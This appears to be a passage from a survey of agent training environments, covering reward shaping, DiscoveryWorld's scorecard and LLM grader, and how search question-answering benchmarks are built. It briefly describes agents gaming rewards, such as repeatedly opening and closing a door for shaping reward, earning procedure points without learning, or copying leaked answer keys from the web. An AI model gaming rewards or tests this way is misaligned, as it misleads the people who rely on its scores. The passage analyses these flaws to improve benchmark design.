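Language models that write reward functions can make similar mistakes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds, including one where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", which they flag when agents average more than 0.5 points but succeed less than 20% of the time. In a world with a strip of lava, agents with rewards that the model wrote in one attempt succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents without extra rewards, although results varied a lot between repetitions.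 Good intermediate rewards helped a lot where the task was too hard to solve by luck. In the larger key-and-door world, success rose from 2.3% without them to 97.6% after the model revised its rewards using the results of short training runs.

Rewarding each condition only once stops agents from repeating a step to collect more reward. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records every condition an agent has met and rewards only new ones, so opening the door earns a reward only the first time. It combines this reward with another that judges each step separately and can reward the same condition repeatedly, so some incentive to repeat may remain. Training needed the intermediate rewards because 96.5% of the runs sampled early on failed, which left most groups of runs without a success to learn from.

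Wang, Tang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best. The cautious chocolate agent never collected a reward twice, yet it scored higher than the bold one under partial credit.

### Potential-based shaping

The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues avoid both problems. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, the extra reward $F$ for an action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

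$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\gamma$ is the task's discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the door has a potential of 1 when open and 0 when closed. Opening the door earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Closing it at the next step earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, or −0.99 after discounting, so the total is zero.

The guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same comes from adding up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, which makes the potentials cancel:

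$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends only on the agent's starting state, so the extra reward shifts every strategy's total by the same amount. The full ranking of strategies, including which one is best, therefore does not change.

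The guarantee rests on some conditions that are easy to break:

- The extra reward must have this exact form, with the same discount factor as the task.
- The potential of the final state must be zero. Without discounting, every strategy must also be certain to reach an end state eventually.
- The potential has to be a function of the state. If it depends on which subgoals the agent has already achieved, the state has to include that record.

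Under the second condition, the bold chocolate agent outscores the cautious one. The cautious agent collects 0.8 on the way but loses it when the episode ends with the chocolate still solid, so its total is 0. The bold agent averages 0.5 because it finishes half the time.

Ng and colleagues tested a potential for ordered subgoals on a grid where an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state includes the number of flags collected so far, $n$. Their potential is

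$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $t$ is a rough estimate of the number of steps the whole route takes. If $t$ is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10. This amounts to partial credit for ordered subgoals, but without the distortion, since the agent ends up with the same total extra reward whichever way it goes.

No other kind of added reward has this guarantee in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that no other kind qualifies even if the guarantee only has to hold in a much smaller set of environments. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to check that for each task.

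The guarantee can also remove the benefit the designer wanted. Many methods for training language models run an agent several times on the same task and update it based on the differences between the runs' total rewards. If every run fails and has its potential subtracted, all the totals are equal and the agent has nothing to learn from. Hu and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 5% chance of success fails all eight runs of a group 66% of the time. In their 24 such groups on the shop task, none of the 192 runs passed, but the quality of the agents' files varied within every group.

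Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential. A run scores 1 for passing plus 0.25 times its final progress. Any run that passes still beats any run that fails, and the bold chocolate agent would average 0.65 to the cautious agent's 0.2. But the order can flip when success rates are close. An agent that passes 20% of the time and makes no progress in its failed runs averages 0.25, while one that passes 10% of the time and gets nine-tenths of the way in its failed runs averages 0.33. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin for agents that start with a success rate of 3%, as theirs did.

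Language models now supply potentials too. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has a model write a progress function for each subtask and combines these functions into a potential, which preserves the guarantee. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has the model return a number between 0 and 1 as the potential, and notes that the guarantee no longer strictly holds if more than about 1% of the model's answers are malformed or out of range. The theory extends to potentials that change over time, so a model can score the same open door 0.3 on one visit and 0.4 on the next, as long as the trainer subtracts the same number on leaving the state that it added on entering. If the trainer queries the model again in between, the numbers no longer cancel, and the agent can again earn reward by opening and closing the door.

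## How DiscoveryWorld scores procedure and understanding

Checking the order of an agent's actions can show that it measured before it answered, but not that it understood the measurement. Jansen and colleagues built DiscoveryWorld to test understanding as well, so it scores each episode separately on whether the agent completed the task, how many relevant actions it took, and whether it can say what it discovered.

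### A colony on Planet X

The agent plays a scientist in a space colony on Planet X. It moves around a grid of 32 by 32 tiles and reads a list of nearby objects. It has 14 kinds of action, such as taking an object, using an instrument on something or talking to a colonist. It also gets two teleport commands, which Jansen and colleagues added because language models were poor at navigating.

The tasks cover eight topics. In the archaeology topic, the agent uses radioisotope readings to find the oldest of several artefacts. In chemistry, it mixes substances to make a rust remover, and in translation, it explores a village to work out what words in an unknown language mean. In the most open-ended topic, colonists feel ill after eating local food, and the agent has to find the cause and fix it. The other four topics are proteomics, a reactor, plant nutrients and a rocket launch.

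Each topic comes in Easy, Normal and Challenge versions. A random seed sets the data and the solution, so in the proteomics topic the species that migrated from an island might be the "vortisquid" with one seed and another animal with the next. The official test uses five seeds for each version, which gives 120 tasks (8 topics × 3 versions × 5 seeds).

### Science that no textbook contains

A model trained on text about ice and stoves can plan ScienceWorld's melting task without learning anything new. Ai2 describes ScienceWorld as asking agents to "re-make" classic discoveries. In DiscoveryWorld, the agent has to find a new relationship that the program generated. ScienceWorld does this on a smaller scale with its unknown substances.

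In DiscoveryWorld's reactor topic, the agent gets several "quantum crystals", each with a resonance frequency that depends on one of five measurable properties. A model may know how to fit a line to data, but it can't have memorized that the frequency in a particular run is 96 times the density plus 102.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, tested how well an agent can do in DiscoveryWorld by recall alone. They gave an agent a law learned from other seeds and had it attempt ten reactor tasks without running experiments. It named the right property but never had the right coefficients, and it completed none of the tasks. Changing the numbers between seeds therefore blocked recall of the solution. But naming the property was enough to earn half of the knowledge marks, so the knowledge score is less well protected against recall than completion is.

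Jansen and colleagues designed DiscoveryWorld so that background knowledge would be useful, as it is for real scientists. In the Challenge version of the archaeology task, for example, the agent must know that radioisotopes decay over time and that stone tools are older than bronze ones. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games designed to test discovery alone, criticises this choice because it mixes discovery with what a model already knows, or else gives the agent a "menu" of possible discoveries. The reactor's five properties are a short menu of this kind. I think the criticism is fair for some topics, such as archaeology, where an agent may fail because it lacks a fact about history and not the ability to experiment, but much weaker for others.

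### One scorecard, line by line

Jansen and colleagues print the scorecard for one reactor task at Normal difficulty. The agent has four crystals, two of which have known frequencies. It has to put each crystal in its own reactor and tune that reactor to the crystal's frequency.

| Line | What the agent must have done | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finished the whole task | Yes or no |
| P1 | Held each crystal | 4 |
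| P2 | Used each of the five instruments on at least one crystal | 5 |
| P3 | Used the critical instrument on every crystal | 4 |
| P4 | Changed the frequency of the two unknown reactors | 2 |
| P5 | Set those two frequencies correctly | 2 |
| P6 | Activated the reactors | 4 |
| Q1 | Stated that frequency depends on the density reading | 1 |
| Q2 | Stated the equation, 96 × density + 102 | 1 |

P1 to P3 reward handling and measuring, so an agent that picks up everything and points every instrument at every crystal gets all 13 of these points without reading any results. P4 gives two points for entering any number. Only P5 and the half of P6 that concerns the unknown crystals require the right answer.

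The six procedure lines add up to 21 points, but the printed total is 25. Later results suggest that 25 is correct and a line is missing. One agent that Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested averaged 70.33% on twelve Normal reactor tasks. If each task is out of 25, that is 211 of 300 possible points. If each is out of 21, it is 177.2 of 252, which is impossible if points are whole numbers. The Challenge version has five crystals, and its scores fit a total of 29, five more than the 24 points the same lines would give. The missing line is therefore worth one point per crystal, perhaps for placing it in a reactor.

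None of these lines rewards the step that matters most for the discovery. With two known crystals, a straight line fits any of the five properties perfectly. Say the known crystals have densities of 10 and 20, temperatures of 15 and 40, and frequencies of 1,062 and 2,022. Then both of these equations fit:

$$f = 96 \times \text{density} + 102 \qquad\qquad f = 38.4 \times \text{temperature} + 486$$

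For a third crystal with a density of 30 and a temperature of 20, the first equation predicts 2,982 and the second 1,254. The agent can only find out which is right by testing a prediction on a reactor. The Challenge version has the same problem because it has three known crystals, and a quadratic curve can be fitted through any three points.

Jansen and colleagues state no rule about the order of the procedure points, which read as a checklist. An agent that enters a frequency before measuring the crystals can earn the same points as one that measures first. The simulator enforces some order, since a reactor won't activate until its frequency is within 2 Hz of the right value. P5 is the only procedure point worded in the present tense, so an agent that overwrites a correct frequency might lose those points.

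### Four agents that the scores tell apart

The three measures are useful because they can give different results for the same agent. The four invented agents below are scored on the 21 printed procedure points for the reactor task.

| Agent | Completed? | Procedure | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never measures, and enters frequencies that happen to be right | Yes | 12 of 21 | 0 of 2 |
| Measures everything, but builds its equation on temperature | No | 17 of 21 | 0 of 2 |
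| Tries all five equations until the reactors start, and never notes which one worked | Yes | 21 of 21 | 0 of 2 |
| Finds and states the law, but runs out of steps before it tunes a reactor | No | 13 of 21 | 2 of 2 |

The second agent is assumed to have activated the two reactors whose frequencies it already knew. It scores four more procedure points than the fourth agent, which made the discovery. The procedure score therefore measures activity, and an agent can score high without learning anything.

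An agent is unlikely to solve the reactor task by luck. In the twelve Normal tasks that Wang, Yuan and colleagues ran, the test crystals they report resonated between about 1,800 and 6,800 Hz. Searching that range in steps of 4 Hz would take around 1,240 tries, more than the 1,000 steps that Jansen and colleagues allow. Luck is more likely to succeed in archaeology, where the agent only has to put a flag beside the right artefact. One of Jansen and colleagues' agents completed three of five Easy archaeology tasks with a procedure score of 27% and no knowledge marks.

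The other patterns also occur in real runs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues ran three comparison agents based on GPT-5.4 on the reactor tasks, for 72 runs in total. None completed a task or earned a knowledge mark, yet their average procedure scores were between 65% and 74%. In the Challenge version of the plant topic, two of the same agents completed nine of twelve tasks, again with no knowledge marks. An agent can do that by finding a spot where a seed sprouted and copying all its nutrient levels into a new field, without learning which nutrients the plants need.

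The fourth pattern appeared when Wang, Yuan and colleagues tried an early version of their system on six plant tasks. The system worked out the hidden rule in every Normal task and a table consistent with the rule in every Challenge task, but it grew no plants successfully because the rest of its planting procedure was faulty.

### Three agents and eleven scientists

Jansen and colleagues tested three agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on all 120 tasks. ReAct writes a short thought before each action. Plan-and-execute writes one step of a plan, carries it out, then writes the next. Hypothesizer keeps a running list of measurements and hypotheses. Agents had 100 steps on Easy tasks and 1,000 on the others, with a spending limit of $125 per task.

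DiscoveryWorld's human baseline comes from 11 hired scientists, each with a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science. They did only the Normal and Challenge versions, because people can't forget what an easier version has taught them. Each task had 9 to 11 participants, who all played the same seed and had at most an hour. Each cell in this table gives procedure, completion and knowledge, in percent. The scientists' figures are averages of the published results for each task.

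| | Easy | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 59 / 38 / 25 | 63 / 18 / 14 | 63 / 18 / 10 |
| Plan-and-execute | 56 / 18 / 11 | 64 / 18 / 2 | 50 / 15 / 1 |
| Hypothesizer | 56 / 28 / 34 | 58 / 23 / 19 | 49 / 8 / 8 |
| Scientists | not tested | 82 / 76 / 65 | 76 / 56 / 44 |

On Normal tasks, the human scientists scored 1.3 times as high as ReAct on procedure and more than four times as high on completion. The procedure scores alone would make the agents look nearly as good as the scientists. It would help to know how a random agent scores. Jansen and colleagues include one in their software but leave it out of their published results.

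The scientists' knowledge score is lower than their completion score, partly because some who got stuck on a reactor task tried one frequency after another. On the Normal reactor task, 60% of the scientists finished, but their average knowledge score was 36%.

The agents and scientists worked under somewhat different conditions. The agents could teleport, while the scientists spent most of their moves walking. The study instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, encouraged the scientists to use spreadsheets and statistics software and allowed second attempts. Everyone played the same seed, so the results capture variation between people but not between versions of a puzzle, and an unusually easy or hard seed could shift a task's average by a lot.

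The agents' averages are also imprecise because each comes from 40 runs. An 18% completion rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between ReAct's 18% and Hypothesizer's 23% on Normal tasks could easily be due to chance.

The agents also failed at some tasks that required no science. Jansen and colleagues added ten tests of ordinary skills, such as picking up an object or going through doors. The three agents completed 44% to 64% of these, and none succeeded in more than one run in five at finding a particular room in a house.

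### Results from 2026

In an April 2026 article, Ai2 wrote that some of the best systems complete only about 20% of the tasks at the higher difficulties, compared with about 70% for scientists. Ai2 doesn't name the systems. Both numbers are close to those from 2024, and Jansen, quoted in the article, refers to the best systems of "a year ago", so the 20% is weak evidence about the models available at the end of 2026.

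In results from October 2026, Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested their system on two of the eight topics, with twelve new tasks per topic at each of the two higher difficulties and a limit of 320 actions. The system writes down rival hypotheses, commits to a prediction from each, and accepts a hypothesis only if an experiment confirms its prediction.

| | Reactor, Normal | Reactor, Challenge | Plants, Normal | Plants, Challenge |
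|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 70 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 0 / 0 | 77 / 42 / 17 | 78 / 50 / 0 |
| Hypothesizer | 74 / 0 / 0 | 68 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 50 / 0 | 84 / 75 / 0 |
| EvoBelief | 89 / 83 / 79 | 84 / 58 / 63 | 82 / 75 / 75 | 85 / 83 / 33 |

The cells again give scores for procedure, completion and knowledge. In the Normal reactor task, ReAct scored 44% on procedure with GPT-4o and 70% with GPT-5.4, but completion stayed at zero. A system that tests its predictions completed 10 of the 12 tasks with GPT-5.4, so the model apparently lacked a method more than ability. However, the researchers supplied much of that method. Ordinary code fits the equations to the measurements, and the researchers redesigned the plant version after the early failure described above.

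Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, used only Easy tasks, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. ReAct completed 7 of 16 test episodes. An agent that first practised on the same eight topics with other seeds, revising its own instructions and notes, completed 15. The runner-up completed 14 but had a slightly higher procedure score (0.90, against 0.88 for the top agent). Gao and colleagues don't report the knowledge score, so it's unclear in how many of the 15 episodes the agent also gave an explanation.

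Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, and neither is a test of the full set of 120 tasks.

### Can a language model grade an explanation?

A program can check whether a reactor is on, but grading the knowledge questions requires reading the notes that a scientist or agent recorded. Jansen and colleagues graded the scientists' notes by hand, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and used GPT-4o to grade the agents. GPT-4o receives the task description, the agent's recorded knowledge and one question from the scorecard, and answers 1 or 0 with a short explanation.

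In one published example, the grader gives credit because the agent noted that the vortisquid's protein levels differ sharply from those of the other species. In another, the grader checks whether the agent learned that "Womple" means something like "bring me". The agent gets 0 because it recorded people using the word but never wrote down a meaning.

A grader can make two kinds of error. Let $k$ be the share of discoveries that an agent really made, $s$ the share of those that the grader credits, and $e$ the share of missing discoveries that it credits by mistake. Then

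$$\text{measured score} = s\,k + e\,(1 - k)$$

Plan-and-execute scored 1% on the Challenge tasks. If it really discovered almost nothing, $e$ can't be much above 1%, so the grader rarely gave credit for discoveries that weren't made. The zeros in the 2026 results also suggest this.

The grader's failure to credit correct answers is a bigger worry. In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' early plant runs, the system's notes described what appeared on the soil instead of what a planted seed would do, and the grader refused to credit them. On the reactor tasks, their system confirmed 18 laws by experiment, and the grader gave full marks for 15 and half marks for the other three. One of those three laws had predicted a frequency of 6,789.88 Hz for a reactor that started at 6,790 Hz. If all 18 laws were right, the grader credited 33 of 36 answers, or 92%. That is decent, but a program had written these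 statements in a tidy form, and the grader could be less reliable on a language model's rambling notes.

A high completion score with no knowledge marks can mean that the agent copied a working solution without understanding it, or that it understood the rule but didn't write it down clearly enough.

The grader also receives every thought in the episode from ReAct, but only a summary of at most 40 entries from Hypothesizer. ReAct could therefore get credit for the right crystal property by naming all five somewhere in 1,000 thoughts, while Hypothesizer loses credit for any detail its summary omits. Asking every agent for one final statement of its findings would remove this difference.

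Jansen and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o agrees with human graders. But they have released the scientists' notes, and people have already graded the scientists' roughly 160 attempts, so anyone could have GPT-4o grade the same notes and count the disagreements.

### Other ways to score a simulated discovery

Many newer benchmarks avoid the problem by scoring only the result. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which presents an agent for discovering physical laws, lists several that compare an answer with a key and report a success rate, including NewtonBench, PhysGym and SciGym. *Unsatz* (2026) tests nine agents on 80 simulated worlds, of which GPT-6 Astra solves 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 38. When these two agents repeated a world, they got the same outcome only 78% of the time, which is a reason to distrust any result based on one run per task.

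Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, tries to rule out luck before testing begins. In each of its 27 environments, the agent has a budget for experiments, and a program checks its final answer. Lorup admits a difficulty level only if a scripted solver succeeds on at least 75% of 64 trial instances and the best strategy that doesn't reason from evidence succeeds on at most 25%. The agent can also read the full scoring rule, so it can't lose marks for not guessing what the designer wanted, as ScienceWorld agents can with the focus action. But luck can still explain some successes. A small model that Lorup trained raised its success rate from 9.0% to 14.8%, which is below the 25% limit, so success alone doesn't show that it was reasoning from its experiments.

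Another approach tests understanding by what an agent can do with it. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* (2025) describes AutumnBench, in which agents explore an environment and then have to predict hidden parts of it, plan a sequence of actions, or notice that something has changed. Across 43 environments, 517 people outperformed the 2025 models Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

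The same idea would work in the reactor task. After the episode, a tester could give the agent the density of a crystal it has never seen, say 42.5, and ask for the frequency. The answer should be 4,182 Hz, and a program can check it without a grader. This test would fail an agent that only copied a working setting and pass one that understood the law but described it badly. The written explanation would still be needed, because an agent could fit the numbers without being able to say which property matters.

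*AstaBench* (2025), which tests research agents on real datasets and other tasks, also uses a language-model grader but gives it more evidence. The grader marks each checklist item separately against the agent's report, its code and the files it produced. An agent that describes an analysis it never ran could still earn marks for the report, but it would have no code to earn the others.

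## How multi-turn search question-answering environments are built

In search question answering, the agent has to find a fact that someone has already written down, whereas in DiscoveryWorld it has to work out a fact that no document contains. A search environment consists of questions with known answers, a collection of documents, a retriever, a rule for reading the agent's actions, a step limit and a check of the final answer, with no simulated physics. Research teams often use the same questions but change the other parts, so two scores on the same question set can come from quite different tests.

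### Questions that need two documents

A common question set is HotpotQA, about 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote from English Wikipedia. *LakeQA* (2026), a newer benchmark, describes how HotpotQA was built. The designers took the opening paragraph of each article and linked two paragraphs when one contained a hyperlink to the other. Annotators then saw a linked pair and wrote a question that required both. These are called bridge questions, and the question about the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance Curious is one of them. For comparison questions, annotators saw two paragraphs from a list of similar things and asked, for example, which of two basketball players played more games. An agent that guesses on such a question is right half the time, as with ScienceWorld's two answer boxes.

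Each question comes with its two source paragraphs. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019) explains that this allows an easy and a hard version of the test. The easy version gives the system ten paragraphs that always include those two, while the hard version gives it all of Wikipedia.

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tests agents on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, first with documents supplied and then with a search over 5.23 million opening paragraphs. The difference between an agent's two scores gives a rough idea of how much trouble it has finding documents, as opposed to reading them.

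### How a retriever picks passages

There are two main kinds of retriever. A keyword retriever ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for the length of the passage. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with the query. The score of passage $d$ for query $q$ is then

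$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_i q_i d_i$$

where $q_i$ and $d_i$ are the numbers in position $i$ of the two lists. The network learns to give texts with related meanings similar numbers, so a query about someone's "birthplace" can match a passage that says "born in". Some teams combine the two kinds. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) merges a keyword ranking with an embedding ranking and gives the agent the top 32 documents for each query.

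A single search is often not enough for a two-hop question. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) took the top 20 paragraphs from a keyword search for each HotpotQA question. These included both source paragraphs for only 35.1% of the questions. Adding every paragraph that those 20 linked to raised the figure to 75.4%. The question about Curious never names Britney Spears, so a search with its wording may well miss the passage about her birth. An agent that can search again can use her name in the second query.

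This also means a weak retriever can make an agent look bad. If a system can search only once and the right paragraphs come back 35% of the time, even the best possible reader will fail most questions unless it remembers or guesses the answers. *Supervising the search process* uses the same retriever for every agent, which makes comparisons between agents fair but doesn't show how much of a low score is due to the retriever.

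### The Curious question, action by action

In Search-R1, the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text and puts a query or an answer between special markers. When a query is complete, the program pauses the model, sends the query to the retriever and adds the retrieved passages to the end of the text. The model then continues writing.

The table shows how the model handled the Curious question. Each search returned three passages, of which Jin and colleagues print one. The last column gives the useful part of that passage.

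| Action | What the model sent | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Curious fragrance information" | Curious is a fragrance by Britney Spears for Elizabeth Arden |
| 2 | Search: "Britney Spears birthplace" | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi |
| 3 | Search: "McComb, Mississippi location" | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |
| 4 | Answer: "McComb, Mississippi" | The episode ends |

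The third search was unnecessary because the model already had the city and state. It may have overlooked them, since just before that search it wrote that it still needed to find out "which city and state that is". Jin and colleagues instead interpret the search as the model verifying its conclusion.

The extra search used up the model's last spare action. The limit is four actions, including the answer, so a fourth search would have ended the episode with no answer and a score of zero. This limit isn't in the prompt, which tells the model it can search "as many times as you want".

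Unlike in ScienceWorld, malformed actions count towards the limit. If the model's text contains neither a query nor an answer, the program adds an instruction to rethink and counts the attempt as one of the four actions.

The retrieved passages and the model's own writing form one continuous text, so the training program has to track which words the model wrote. Jin and colleagues update the model only on those words. When they also trained it to predict the retrieved passages, its average score over seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

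### The setting that others copied

Search-R1 retrieves passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using E5, an embedding retriever. Jin and colleagues chose three passages per query because earlier work had done so, then tested the choice by training separate models with one, three and five passages, which scored 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400 on average. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage often misses the needed fact and that five bring in too much irrelevant text. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the gap between three and five may be partly chance.

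Many later studies reuse this setting with small changes. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) uses the same search program and tests on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the 2018 Wikipedia and E5 but allows five turns. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three passages and allows ten turns.

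*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adds the paragraphs that come with HotpotQA and two similar question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, to the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. This ensures that the collection contains the needed facts. Otherwise, a question can be impossible to answer because the 2018 copy leaves out a fact or words it differently, and the failure counts against the agent.

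### Small and large collections

A team can also build the whole collection from a question set's own paragraphs instead of using a full Wikipedia collection. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents over several turns, did this for HotpotQA. Its training and development questions come with ten paragraphs each, nearly a million in total. Removing duplicates left 509,308 passages, about a tenth of the 5.23 million in HotpotQA's own Wikipedia collection.

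The small collection makes searching easier because it is certain to contain both source paragraphs for every test question, and fewer other passages compete with them. It also leaves out most of what a real search would bring up, such as articles about other people with the same name.

Studies can pair the same question set with passage collections of very different sizes. Wang, Li and colleagues use 5,902,082 passages for 2WikiMultiHopQA, over eleven times as many as for HotpotQA. *DetouR* (2026), which adds a routing tool to search agents, reverses this, with 5.23 million passages for HotpotQA and 415,000 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Which of the two is easier for an agent could therefore depend on the study.

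| Study | Collection for HotpotQA | Most searches before an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2018 Wikipedia | 3 |
| *Learning Calibrated Confidence* | 2018 Wikipedia plus the question sets' own paragraphs | 3 |
| *DetouR* | 5.23 million article abstracts | 6 |
| YSS and colleagues | 2018 Wikipedia | 9 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 509,308 of the question set's own paragraphs | 16 |

The last figure is so high because their agent can send four queries at once in each of up to five steps. The number of passages per search also varies. An agent in *DetouR* gets ten at a time and can see up to 60 before it answers, while an agent in Search-R1 can see up to nine.

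These differences make it hard to compare results between studies. Wang, Li and colleagues and YSS and colleagues both trained a version of Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA with GRPO, a standard method. The first team's model answered 56.6% of the questions correctly and the second team's 30.7%. The larger number of searches and the smaller collection probably explain part of the gap, but the teams also trained and tested their models differently, so it's impossible to say how large that part is.

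The questions can affect difficulty more than the number of passages does. Wang, Li and colleagues gave MuSiQue their smallest collection, with 139,416 passages, but their best agent scored only 27% on it, compared with 66% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Saved copies and the live web

Wikipedia is tidier than the rest of the web. A team that wants messier sources can save a fixed collection of web pages or let the agent use a live search engine.

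A saved collection always returns the same results for the same query if the retriever doesn't change. Wang, Li and colleagues used a January 2026 snapshot of the Semantic Scholar database, with about 3 million papers and 30 million citation links. Their agent has to find all the papers relevant to a request, and another team could repeat the test years later with the same search results. The drawback is that a team has to make sure the collection contains the answers, because the agent can't search outside it.

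The live web has no such limit, but it changes. A page that answered a question in March may be gone by June, and the search engine may rank its results differently. Two agents tested a month apart therefore face slightly different conditions, and a team can't rerun the first test under the original ones.

The live web may also contain the answer key. *DetouR* tests on HotpotQA's development questions because the answers to the official test questions aren't public. The development answers are public, so a live search for a question's exact wording could lead to a copy of the dataset. An agent that copied the answer from there would get full marks without finding either supporting fact. With a saved collection of pages, a team can look for such copies and delete them once.

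An old collection causes the opposite problem, because its facts go out of date. The passage on McComb in the Search-R1 example gives the town's population as 12,790, from the 2010 census. An agent that reported a more recent figure from memory would be marked wrong on a question written from that passage.

### Facts the model already knows

Language models' training data includes much of Wikipedia, so they can answer some questions without searching. Jin and colleagues measured this by training the same models with and without a search tool. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.539 without search and 0.638 with it. On HotpotQA, the scores were 0.242 and 0.433.

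Larger models can answer more questions from memory. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.488 without search and 0.528 with it, so it could reach over 90% of its score with search without opening a document. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a high score on Bamboogle is still weak evidence that an agent searches well.

These models date from 2024, and stronger ones can presumably answer more questions from memory. A team can check this for its own agent by running it once with the search tool switched off, which takes very little compute.

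YSS and colleagues try to stop the model from answering from memory by telling it in the prompt to use only information that the search engine returned. The environment can't enforce this, so a model that remembers where Britney Spears was born can run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory.

A question set based on Wikipedia can't invent its facts, as ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld do, without also rewriting the articles.

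### Searching doesn't change the world

In a simulated laboratory, what happens next depends on the agent's action and on the present state of the world. In a search environment, what comes back depends only on the query. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, a method for training search agents, write the two parts of a search episode separately, and this part has no state in it. Side by side with the ScienceWorld version:

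$$\text{laboratory: } T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{search: } P(o_{t+1} \mid a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $o_{t+1}$ is the text the agent reads next. The search query "Britney Spears birthplace" returns the same passages whether it's the agent's first query or its last, but the result of turning on the stove in ScienceWorld depends on whether there is a pot on it.

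Zhong and colleagues therefore define the state as the history of the episode so far: the agent's thoughts, its queries and the passages it has read. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* also notes that HotpotQA has no explicit environment state, unlike Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A Sokoban player can get a box permanently stuck by pushing it into a corner, but a search query cannot make an irreversible change to the document collection.

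A comparison question does not require the searches to happen in a particular order. In another example from Jin and colleagues, the model had to name a profession that Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow share. It searched for both at once, learned about Jericho, then searched for Barlow and found that both are musicians. Looking up Barlow first would have worked just as well.

An agent has to solve a bridge question in order only if it doesn't already know the linking name. In ScienceWorld, by contrast, an agent has to open the freezer even if it already knows everything about freezing.

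Mistakes in a search environment can still have lasting effects. Every search uses up a turn, the final answer can't be changed, and a misleading passage stays in the agent's context. Zhong and colleagues describe "tunnel vision", in which an agent reads irrelevant results early on and builds its later reasoning on them instead of starting again. They address this by intervening during training. For example, if a search brings the model no closer to the right answer, the model gets a hint to work out what is missing and write a new query. Searching doesn't change the collection, so the agent can always recover by trying a new query if it has turns left and thinks to do so.

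A fixed collection, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, also makes repeated runs easy because there is nothing to restore between them. Methods such as GRPO compare several runs of the same task, so every run has to start from the same state. de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, point out that this is unrealistic for agents on live systems, where restoring the starting state may be impractical.

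### Searches and household chores in one framework

Some teams use the same software to train and test agents on both kinds of environment. Wang, Li and colleagues use four kinds of task. In each, the model receives the latest observation, a record of its earlier actions and a description of the tools it can use, and replies with a tool call. The household task is ALFWorld and the shopping task is WebShop, both of which also appear in AgentBoard.

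| Task | What the agent can do | Step limit | Main reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Search (up to four queries at once) or answer | 5 | Whether the answer matches the key |
| Finding academic papers | Search, or follow the citations of a paper | 5 | Relevance of the newly found papers |
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | One command from a list of valid ones | 20 | Whether the agent completed the chore |
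| Online shopping (WebShop) | One action available on the current page | 15 | How well the purchase fits the request |

All four tasks use the same interface but different rewards. Only the paper search gives credit for progress at every step. A second language model rates each newly found paper, and the agent earns the sum of the three highest ratings. It loses 0.5 points for repeating a search, which discourages it from collecting rewards for the same query. In the question task, finding only the first of two facts earns nothing. In all four tasks, the agent also earns a reward for correctly formatted tool calls, which makes training easier, but it earns this reward even when the query is useless.

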